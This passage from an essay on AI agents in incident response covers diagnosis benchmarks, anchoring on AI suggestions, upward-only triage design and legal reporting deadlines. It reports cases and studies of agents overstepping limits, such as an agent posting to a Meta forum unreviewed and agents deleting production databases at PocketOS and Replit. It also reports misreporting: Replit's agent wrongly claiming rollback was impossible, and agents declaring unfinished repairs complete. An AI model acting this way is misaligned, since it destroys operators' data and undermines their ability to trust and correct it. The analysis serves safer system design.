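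The 44% reduction applies only to supported incidents, and teams probably write troubleshooting programs for faults they already understand. If a fifth of incidents were supported and took as long as the rest, the reduction would shorten the average outage by about 9%. The engineer can also start some fixes from the dashboard, so part of the saving may come from quicker repairs rather than better diagnosis. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say whether the 44% comes from an A/B test or from a comparison with earlier incidents. They also report that machine-learning detection increased the number of findings by 195%, which is an improvement only if most of the findings are relevant.

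### How often agents find the cause

In benchmarks for diagnosis, researchers break a test system on purpose, so they know the true cause, and then ask an agent to find it. *Cloud-OpsBench* has 754 cases from two sample applications, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. Wang and colleagues save the state of the broken system, so every agent investigates the same fault. An answer counts as right only if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault.

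Eleven models averaged 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticket system, with best scores of 78% and 68%. Scores varied widely between faults. On the ticket system, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Those hard cases were performance faults, such as network delays, during which every service could look healthy. The agents also chose their answers from a list of possible components and fault types. An on-call engineer has no such list, so an agent would probably do worse in a real outage of the same difficulty.

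*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 500 cases, some with more than one cause. On average, the models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but the exact set of causes in only 20.7%.

Somewhat newer models do no better than this. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on two older benchmarks, and it named the right cause first in 51.2% of cases on average. A specialised diagnosis agent using the same model did so in 16.8%. Today's models are stronger again, but Huang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to a lack of knowledge about the particular system, which a better model won't necessarily have. In one case, the agent blamed the network-error counter that had jumped the most, but that counter is always erratic under load. The true cause was an overloaded processor, whose reading had moved much less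 but from a baseline near zero.

When Huang and colleagues added diagnostic tools and lessons from earlier cases, average accuracy across four models rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. Past cases don't always help, though. When Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful investigations with similar symptoms, accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the shop but fell from 58% to 56% on the ticket system, perhaps because the same symptoms can have different causes.

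Engineers also get diagnoses wrong, as the case of the 391 database sessions shows. Wang and colleagues compared the models only with each other, so an agent that is right half the time might be better or worse than the person it advises. These benchmarks also provide little evidence about false alarms, because every test includes a fault. *Causely* (2026), a benchmark by a company that sells diagnosis software, repeats its questions when the system is healthy and the correct answer is that there is no root cause. Any team can run this test on its own agent.

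### Right answers with weak evidence

For each fault, Wang and colleagues also listed the facts an investigation has to establish, and allowed for different ways of finding them. GPT-5's results on the shop, calculated from the published rates, are below.

| | Evidence complete | Evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 35% | 33% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 4% | 28% |

So nearly half of GPT-5's right answers lacked some of the evidence for them. In the same table, its diagnosis was right 90% of the time when the evidence was complete and 54% when it was incomplete. An engineer who can't tell whether a diagnosis is right can therefore often judge how likely it is to be right by looking for gaps in the evidence. This check is less reliable with weaker models. The small model Qwen3-14B was right only about 60% of the time even with complete evidence.

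Wang and colleagues read 100 investigations from three models that had reached the right answer with what the benchmark counted as incomplete evidence. Only 5% had used a valid route that the benchmark didn't list. In 73%, the agent had stopped at an error message that hinted at the cause, and in 22% it had guessed between explanations that were still open.

A lucky guess scores full marks in a benchmark but can mislead someone who has to choose a fix. In one of the cases, a login service couldn't reach its database. The agent saw the service fail to connect on port 34001 and correctly blamed an invalid port, but it never checked which port the database was using (3306). A crashed database would also have refused the connection, but the fix would have been to restart it. The engineer therefore gets a correct diagnosis without the evidence to confirm it or the port number needed to correct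 the configuration.

Links to evidence help an engineer check a diagnosis only if they point to the right object. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) tested a model five times on a fault that blocked DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses. Each time, the model identified the right cause but cited the wrong evidence. An engineer who followed the link would have looked at the wrong object, and might reasonably have rejected the correct diagnosis or accepted it and repaired the wrong object.

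Fang and colleagues found the same gap. Their models named a correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptoms by a verified chain of causes in only 61.5%. People may also put too much trust in agents that guess well from familiar clues, because the same clue may mean something else next time.

Part of the problem comes from the software around the model. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, first in a simple loop and then in Codex. On the ticket system, the share of investigations with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%, and accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. The Codex investigations used about 60% more tokens. So at least 14% of them had complete evidence but still ended in the wrong conclusion.

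*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 investigations to find where agents go wrong. Failing agents drifted to unrelated services, repeated shallow queries, or left decisive evidence unused. One agent reached the faulty service but didn't check its metrics, then went back to the symptom and blamed the service affected by the fault. Adding a component that ties claims to evidence and another that verifies the diagnosis raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

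### Anchoring on the first suggestion

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer a person sees. A language model's suggestion is a strong anchor because it comes early and reads well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a fluent explanation makes advice seem more credible, whatever its quality.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that people moved on average 51% of the way from their own assessment to the AI's. If an engineer who thought a bad release was 20% likely moved as far towards an agent's estimate of 80%, they would end up at about 50%. People moved towards the advice whether it was better or worse than their own answer, and the effect was stronger under time pressure, which on-call engineers normally face.

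Explanations are a less effective safeguard than they seem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), a standard type of explanation tended to keep participants closer to a model's answer when they used it to predict sale prices.

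Anchoring doesn't always do much harm. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists could judge the tissue images for themselves. An engineer who sees only the graphs an agent has selected is less able to judge independently, so the earlier results may be closer to her situation. None of these experiments involved an outage, so the size of the effect in operations is unknown.

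*The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, argues that a reviewer must divide her limited time between checking what the AI found and searching for what it missed. She may also treat the AI's agreement with her as confirmation. In the payment outage, Ana suspected a slow database because payments were waiting. If an agent had suggested the same thing for the same reason, she would have felt surer without having any new evidence.

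An engineer can reduce anchoring by writing down her own first guess before she sees the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. It needn't add any time, because an investigation like Google's takes about two minutes and she can write one line while it runs. If her guess and the agent's differ, the team has two explanations to test.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This favours the short "next check" over another paragraph of reasoning. Showing a rival cause also helps, because it gives the engineer something to look for besides support for the first claim. Google shows a single lead, which is quick to read but lacks this protection.

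Agents can anchor too, for example on a guess in the ticket that describes the fault. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns software for autonomous heavy vehicles, gives several model-based analysts the same neutral record of the incident and has them work separately. One looks for a recent code change that could have caused the fault and answers only if it finds evidence of one. If the ticket names a suspected cause, an additional analyst evaluates it. Analysts that use the same model may still miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have seen different data.

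### A forum answer at Meta

In March 2026, bad advice from an AI agent led to a serious security incident at Meta. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added Meta's detailed response.

A Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. Only that engineer was supposed to see the answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this gave Meta staff access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The access lasted almost two hours according to The Verge, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta graded the incident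 SEV1, its second-highest severity. A spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

The agent posted its answer without permission, bypassing the one person who could have reviewed it first. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, left this out in saying that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Headlines calling the agent "rogue" omit that a person, not the agent, changed the access to the data. A rule that humans must carry out every change would therefore not have prevented the incident.

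A warning label didn't prevent the incident either. Clayton said that the post carried a disclaimer and that the employee's own reply showed they knew they were talking to a bot. The employee apparently didn't test the advice, and Clayton said that other checks would have avoided the incident. The Verge doesn't report what the advice was, but if it concerned access settings, as the outcome suggests, the most useful check would have been to list everyone who would gain access before applying the change. Meta could also have given the agent read-only credentials for the forum, which would have kept it from posting the answer unreviewed.

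## Severity, paging and escalation decisions

An engineer can reject a bad suggestion about the cause of an outage only if someone has told her about the outage. Whether she is told depends on triage. Companies often automate triage as one step, although it involves several decisions with different risks.

### Nine decisions

The table gives a model one of three levels of authority over each decision. "Propose" means a person accepts or rejects the model's answer. "Upwards only" means the model may act alone, but only to tell more people or tell them sooner. "None" means a person decides from the evidence without a recommendation from the model, because a recommendation could anchor someone who is tired and wants to go back to sleep.

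| Decision | Model's authority | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Group related alerts | Propose | Shows them together; each stays visible and keeps its own severity |
| Suppress alerts | Propose | Drafts a rule; an engineer approves it and ordinary code applies it |
| Set severity | Upwards only | Raises a severity; only a person lowers it |
| Choose the team | Upwards only | Calls in another team; the first keeps the incident until the other accepts it |
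| Wake someone | Upwards only | Pages the on-call engineer; can't cancel or delay a page |
| Declare an incident | Upwards only | Opens one; a person can stand it down |
| Close an incident | None | Collects measurements of recovery |
| Notify customers | Propose | Drafts the message; a person sends it |
| Notify authorities | None | Collects facts and calculates deadlines |

The starting point suggested earlier was for the model to draft a severity and a person to set it. Letting the model raise a severity is a reasonable next step because false escalations are easier to notice than missed ones. A false escalation wakes an engineer, who complains the next morning, and the team adjusts the system. A missed escalation produces no message, so the team may hear about the outage from customers hours later and may never connect it to an alert that the model graded too low.

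If the team tunes the model using engineers' complaints, nearly all the feedback will be about false alarms, so each adjustment will make the model raise fewer alerts, even if it is already missing outages.

### Forty serious alerts in 20,000

Suppose a company gets 20,000 alerts a month and 40 of them are serious. The table compares three models.

| Model | Serious alerts caught | False escalations | Accuracy |
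|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 0 of 40 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly escalates 1% of the rest | 38 of 40 | 200 | 99.0% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly escalates 14.2% of the rest | 38 of 40 | 2,834 | 85.8% |

The first model is useless but has the highest accuracy, because 19,960 of the 20,000 alerts aren't serious. The second is very good by current standards but still misses two serious alerts a month.

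The third model's false-positive rate comes from *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a group of cooperating agents that triage security alerts. The group's false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent. At 14.2%, this company's engineers would get about 94 false escalations a day, and only one in 76 escalations would be real.

Serious problems can be even rarer in practice. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied four services at a large internet company that raised 10.7 million alerts and had 618 incidents in nine days, or about one incident for every 17,000 alerts. A single incident usually sets off many alerts, so the share of alerts that mattered was higher, but probably still small. A team should therefore ask a vendor how many serious alerts its system missed and how many false escalations it made, and ignore the overall accuracy.

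### An upward-only design

A safe design combines fixed rules, which set a minimum, with a model that can only add to them.

1. A fixed rule gives each alert a minimum severity, based on the service and the symptom. For example, failing payments are always at least severity 2, where 1 is the most serious.
2. If the minimum calls for a page, the system pages the on-call engineer at once. The model works in parallel and adds what it finds.
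3. For every other alert, the model has two minutes to suggest a severity. The alert gets the minimum or the model's grade, whichever is more serious.
4. If the model returns nothing usable in that time, the system calls a person.
5. If the engineer doesn't acknowledge a page within five minutes, the system calls a second engineer.
6. Only a person can lower a severity, and the system records who did it and why.
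7. Every week, an engineer reviews a sample of the alerts that didn't lead to a page.

Suppose payments start timing out at 2 a.m. The model suggests severity 4 because a similar alert cleared by itself last month, but the fixed rule keeps the alert at 2, so the engineer still gets paged. On another night, a disk alert has a minimum severity of 4. The fixed rule would leave it there, but the model raises it to 2 because the disk belongs to the orders database and will be full within the hour.

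The minimum also protects against models that avoid the top grade. In *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026), three older language models graded 600 software vulnerabilities, and two of them almost never chose "Critical". The result may not apply to outages or to newer models. A team can test its own model by having it grade the first alerts from last year's worst incidents.

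The agents in *CORTEX* took a median of 152 seconds to triage a ticket, compared with 28 seconds for a single prompt. A delay of two and a half minutes is acceptable for a ticket that can wait, but an alert that a fixed rule already recognises as urgent should page someone before the model has finished.

The fourth step needs an exception for when the model is completely unavailable. Calling a person about each of 20,000 alerts a month would mean 28 calls an hour. Instead, one call should report that triage has stopped, and the alerts should then follow the rules the team used before it had a model. The fifth step is older than language models. *DeepTriage* (2020) describes an incident system that pages a primary on-call engineer for the three highest severities and calls a secondary one if the first doesn't answer.

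Letting the AI raise an alert's severity but not lower it also limits what an attacker can do by planting text in the alert. A line such as "this is only a test" can't cancel a page. Planted text can still cause false pages, and a flood of them could distract engineers from a real attack. The system should combine repeated pages about the same problem into one, while keeping every alert visible.

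### Finding the alerts it missed

A weekly review of unescalated alerts can easily miss the serious ones if the sample is random. The second model in the table leaves 19,762 alerts unescalated, two of them serious, so a random sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of including either one. A better sample includes at least one alert from each alert rule, with extra ones from critical services and from cases that the model nearly escalated. The team should also check every outage that customers reported first, to see whether the system had received an alert and failed to escalate it.

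Test alerts give a more direct estimate of the miss rate. Suppose the team feeds in 60 realistic serious alerts and the model escalates them all. A model that missed 5% of such alerts would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the true miss rate is probably below 5%. The result applies only to the kinds of fault the team thought to include.

### Grouping and suppressing alerts

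COLA, a system described in *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (2024), groups alerts that have the same cause. It uses statistics on which alerts tend to occur together and passes only the uncertain pairs to a language model. On three sets of alerts from a cloud provider, it missed 6% to 12% of the pairs that belonged together and 8% to 11% of the pairs it linked were unrelated.

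If a link between alerts is missed, two people may investigate the same fault. A wrong link is more dangerous because it can place the first sign of a second outage inside an incident someone is already handling. Zhao and colleagues warn that errors at this stage hide evidence and delay a team from taking ownership. Each alert in a group should therefore keep its own severity. COLA shows engineers the reason for each link, which makes a wrong one easier to spot.

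AlertGuardian goes further and hides most alerts. Its filter adds an imaginary alert that fires every minute, and a small specialised model learns which real alerts tend to occur alongside it. The filter treats those that are nearly always present as noise. It removed between 93.8% and 95.5% of alerts on the four services. On one gaming platform, this reduced the daily number from about 300,000 to 15,000.

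The filter achieved an F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts. F1 combines recall, the share of critical alerts that the filter kept, with precision, the share of kept alerts that were critical. A filter with this score could miss none of the critical alerts or 15% of them, depending on its precision. Yu, Mai and colleagues used incident reports to identify critical alerts, so an alert about a problem that nobody reported counted as noise.

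A language model then decides whether the remaining alerts need action, and the system stays silent if they don't. On one service, this decision was right 98.5% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were missed incidents. The gaming platform's mean time to recovery fell from 156 minutes to 21, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop came from AlertGuardian.

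The safest part of AlertGuardian suggests changes to alert rules and leaves the decision to engineers. It first tests each change against past alerts to confirm that no critical alert would disappear. Engineers still accepted only 375 of 1,174 suggestions. They approved 81% of those that removed duplicate rules, but only 11% of those that added time-based conditions, such as ignoring a daily spike. Without human approval, the rejected time-based changes would have taken effect.

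A time-based silence is safer if it can end automatically. *A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026) describes a system that learns to ignore a harmless nightly job but ends the silence if it detects a sudden spike, a steady upward drift or a simultaneous anomaly in a related service. The silence should also have an expiry date, because a fault that stays at the same level for long enough can come to look normal.

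### Choosing the team

*Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) cites research by Chen and colleagues that found sending an incident to the wrong team can delay mitigation by up to ten times. But existing routing is often accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), 90.7% of incidents detected by monitoring reached the right team at the first attempt, partly because the monitor put the service's name in the ticket title. Of the incidents detected by people, 14.3% needed reassignment. A routing model may therefore need to be right more than 90% of the time to improve on a simple rule.

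Microsoft has tried several such models on its own cloud services. *Large Language Models Can Provide Accurate and Interpretable Incident Triage* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes COMET, which filters out unimportant logs and uses a language model to extract keywords. The paper reports that COMET improved accuracy and reduced time to mitigate in over six months of use. *Intelligent Triage* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reuses individual reasoning steps from past routing decisions, and reports an accuracy gain of about ten percentage points. That gain would halve the errors if accuracy was 80% before, but remove only a fifth of them if it was 50%.

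*Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) assigns incidents using an agent for each candidate team. Each agent queries its team's monitoring data, shares what it finds and votes on which team should take the incident. If no team wins a majority, the system tries new candidates, for up to five rounds. On three months of past incidents, the first assignment was right 54.7% of the time, and 91.7% of incidents reached the right team within five assignments. The best earlier method scored 43.4% and 67.6%. When the agents couldn't query the monitoring data, Triangle's score after five assignments fell to 65.8%, so most of its advantage came from access to that data.

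On six live services, the first assignment was right between 64% and 97% of the time. The 64% came from a service whose monitors generated tickets with standard wording and little detail. The paper doesn't explain why accuracy was so much higher than in the offline test. The average time until the right team was working on an incident fell by between 18% and 91% compared with the previous three months.

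Microsoft Azure has described a production system in which each team has one agent that accepts or rejects incoming incidents. Accuracy was 90%, and one team's time to mitigate fell by 38%. An engineer reviews every incident the agent accepts, but the agent can pass a rejected one to another team without review. Wrong rejections are the more dangerous error, because two agents could keep sending an outage back and forth while nobody works on it. The first team should stay responsible for an incident until a person on the other team accepts it, and a second rejection should page someone.

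### Outages that users report first

Google's Detectr, the system mentioned earlier that turns users' complaints into outage reports, is an example of automatic escalation that only adds reports. It discards irrelevant posts and groups of complaints that look like noise, then sends the rest to the responsible team. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that teams in Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use it, and that it has reduced the impact on customers by "hundreds of cumulative hours".

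Detectr must sometimes discard complaints about a real outage. But the ordinary alerts still arrive, so the team is no worse off than it would be without Detectr. The same model would be far more dangerous if Google used a lack of complaints as a reason to ignore an alert.

Google hasn't published the number of outages behind those hours or the rate of false reports, so we don't know how much of engineers' time the method takes. It also needs a lot of users, because Google treats the volume of complaints as a sign of severity. A company with 50 business customers may get only one or two complaints before the damage is done.

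### The cost of too many pages

The main objection to upward-only escalation is alert fatigue. People who get many false pages respond more slowly to real ones, or ignore them. No team could page someone for every alert at the company that Yu, Mai and colleagues studied, where more than 70% of systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute and some raised tens of thousands a day without a single failure.

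Fatigue can make a more sensitive model worse overall. Suppose the second model above catches 95% of the 40 serious alerts and makes 200 false escalations a month, and engineers act promptly on 98% of the real ones. About 37 serious alerts then get a prompt response (40 × 0.95 × 0.98). Another model catches 99% but makes 2,000 false escalations, and the tired engineers act promptly on only 85% of the real ones, so about 34 get a prompt response (40 × 0.99 × 0.85). These response rates are invented, but a team can measure its own by recording how quickly people acknowledge pages.

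Teams should limit false pages, but they can do so without letting the model lower a severity. Much of the noise comes from bad alert rules, which engineers can correct once instead of having a model judge every alert. Low-severity alerts can also wait in a visible queue until morning. For pages that the model adds, the team could set a limit, such as two false pages per engineer per week. If the model exceeds it, an engineer decides whether to raise the paging threshold, knowing that the model will then miss more incidents. Pages that the fixed rules require should not count towards the limit.

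### Legal deadlines

Some incidents also have legal reporting deadlines. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive covers organisations in important sectors, including energy companies and cloud providers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, which follow its reporting rules instead of those in NIS2. The deadlines below come from Article 23 of NIS2 and from Delegated Regulation 2025/301, which supplements DORA.

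| | NIS2: significant incidents | DORA: major incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Second report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first report |
| Final report | Within one month of the second report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report |

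Suppose a bank becomes aware of a payment outage at 14:07 on Monday. If it classifies the outage as major at 16:00, the first report is due by 20:00. If it waits until noon on Tuesday to classify it, the report is due by 14:07 that day, because the 24-hour limit comes first. If it classifies the outage as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from then to report.

Under DORA, if a model grades an incident too low and staff classify it late as a result, the first report can be delayed, even beyond 24 hours after the bank became aware of the incident. Under NIS2, the company's own severity grade does not affect the deadline. The legal categories also differ from internal severities. For example, one of DORA's thresholds is more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function, and an outage can exceed this limit while its internal severity stays the same.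 A simple timer that alerts the compliance team after 90 minutes of downtime is more reliable here than a model's judgement.

A model may flag an incident to the compliance team as possibly reportable, but it should never decide that one isn't. A bank can later reclassify a reported incident as non-major, but it can't undo a missed reporting deadline. Whether a company is "aware" of an incident when a model has flagged it but nobody has read the flag is also a question for lawyers. It is less likely to matter if every such flag immediately pages a named person and the system records the time.

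NIS2 takes effect through each country's own law, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to how companies file these reports. Someone should check the deadlines against the current official texts and put them into a fixed rule, rather than rely on a model's training data.

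## Production changes an AI system should not make on its own

If a model gives an alert the wrong severity, a person can correct it once they notice. But some production changes are irreversible and do their damage before anyone can notice. In April 2026, an AI agent made such a change while working on a different task.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, kept its production database at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The two main accounts of the incident are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it had a routine task in the staging environment, a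 copy of the system for testing.

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with a key or password.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token, a key that authorises requests to Railway, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
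4. The token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request, which named the volume by its ID.
5. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and PocketOS lost access to its backups as well.

Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

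Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. The data had survived the deletion, but PocketOS spent most of a weekend without it because Railway couldn't tell Crane, even after 30 hours, whether recovery was possible.

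The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane's post, published on the Saturday, refers to "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April the day before the incident. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give the 24th. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is filed under 27 April, and Leib's article implies Saturday 25 April. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while the copy in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is dated 27 April, probably because of a time difference. The OECD entry also mentions a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post.

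Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far users can restrict a Railway token. Crane writes that they cannot restrict one by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and users can limit a project token to one environment. The token in the PocketOS incident covered the whole account, and he concedes that this broadest kind was the easiest to create. However, these levels restrict only where a token works, and don't limit which operations it can perform there. A token for managing production domains could presumably still have deleted a production volume, so a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion.

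They also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which says wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. Customers could hardly have planned on those copies. Another Railway customer, nouvic (2026), asked in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance* whether the company kept infrastructure-level snapshots, and someone replied on the forum that it didn't offer them.

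Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them. The older route that the agent used had no delay, but Railway has since added one.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model produced this explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the request, though many headlines called it a confession. It is still useful for the rule the agent quoted against itself, which forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. A request to Railway isn't a git command, so the rule, taken literally, didn't cover the deletion.

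### Replit, DataTalks.Club and Kiro

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares PocketOS with two earlier cases. In one, from July 2025, the founder of SaaStr was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted the production database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback feature restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have stopped trying to recover the data.

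In February 2026, an agent moving DataTalks.Club's systems ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. Terraform creates and removes cloud systems using a record of what exists, and this record was out of date. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived only because a copy existed where the agent couldn't reach it. These cases are public because the owners wrote about them, so they are not evidence of how often such deletions happen.

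The cause of the best-known case at a large company is more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes in December 2025, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment. A tool that shows customers their cloud costs was down for 13 hours in one region. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

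Amazon's reply is probably right about the permissions, but they determined how much damage a bad choice could do, and the agent still made that choice. The same is true of PocketOS. A person with that token could also have deleted the volume, but probably wouldn't have gone looking for the token to fix a problem in staging. If access settings were at fault, that is a reason not to give agents such permissions.

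### Vague instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a test of how often agents overstep. It has 69 families of operations tasks, such as rolling back a release, deleting an old branch of code or silencing an alert. Each family has 32 versions, making 2,208 prompts in total. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they name the target (four levels) and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system (two levels). The correct action is the same in every version of a task. The agents ran with confirmation switched off, and a program compared the system before and after to identify what they had changed.

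Of all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% crossed at least one boundary, by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task needed. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%, which the paper's abstract presents as a share of all runs. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published rates.

| Agent and model | Runs in which it acted | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, runs in which it acted |
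|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 has one of the lowest rates per action, but the highest overall because it nearly always acted. It asked a clarifying question in 1.7% of runs, compared with 38% to 45% for Haiku 4.5. A team choosing an agent therefore needs both the per-action rate and the overall rate.

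How clearly the prompt identified the target mattered most. When the prompt named a unique target, agents that acted changed a wrong one in 9.6% of runs. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", this rose to 75.1%. Vague wording about the action did less harm, because an agent that knew the target could often work out what to do.

The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). So an operator can't count on an agent to become more careful as the possible damage grows.

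The agents also did worst on the kind of work on-call engineers do. They exceeded the scope of the task in 16.0% of runs on release pipelines, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji and colleagues explain that these last tasks go through shared settings, so an agent may target the right service and still change a routing or alerting rule that applies to many others. The 77.2% comes from few tasks, since the paper lists seven families in that group and elsewhere counts only three.

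These rates would not carry over directly to a company's own systems. Ji and colleagues made most of the prompts vague on purpose, and a specific instruction such as "restart pay-2" removes the main source of error. Some of the services were imitations. Most of the models were small, and today's best would probably make fewer mistakes. But people under pressure do write vague instructions, and a team that lets an agent act alone switches off confirmation.

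### Repairs that stop early or go too far

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are close to the current best. In each of 20 tasks, agents had an hour to repair a broken application, which was an online shop, a business management system or an imitation of the chat service Slack. The 3,000 trials covered ten pairings of model and agent software, at several settings for how long the model reasons.

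An agent passed only if the service worked under continuing traffic and the repair held after a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault. The agent also had to leave protected data and unrelated settings alone. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials.

In 448 of the failures, the agent changed a setting in a way the task didn't permit. Fu and colleagues have details of 439 of these. In 261, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. In 70, the agent changed a neighbouring setting in the right part, and in 57 it changed the right setting by too much. The other 51 involved protected settings of the database server. The agents' credentials evidently allowed all of these changes. Because the checks were hidden, some of the changes may have been reasonable attempts by an agent that didn't know the limit.

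Agents also misjudged when they had finished. In 595 trials on the twelve tasks with more than one fault, the agent carried out only part of the correct repair. It declared the job complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. An agent's statement that an incident is over is therefore weak evidence, which matters if a team relies on it to close the incident or let the engineer stop work.

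Agents carried out every step of the repair in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of these trials passed. Many agents stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining. Others undid their repairs. In 38 trials, the agent set the size of a database connection pool correctly and then raised it above the safe maximum. In the payment outage, this would be like restoring the limit to 200, seeing that some payments were still slow, and raising it to 2,000, which could overload the database.

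Agents that stopped making changes after a complete repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that continued. Some of this gap may arise because agents keep making changes when the system still looks unhealthy. More reasoning helped only a little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled.

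Thirteen of the 20 tasks used the same application, and each task had only three trials per setting, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain. Fu and colleagues also didn't test any engineers, so the study doesn't show how many people would have made the same mistakes within an hour.

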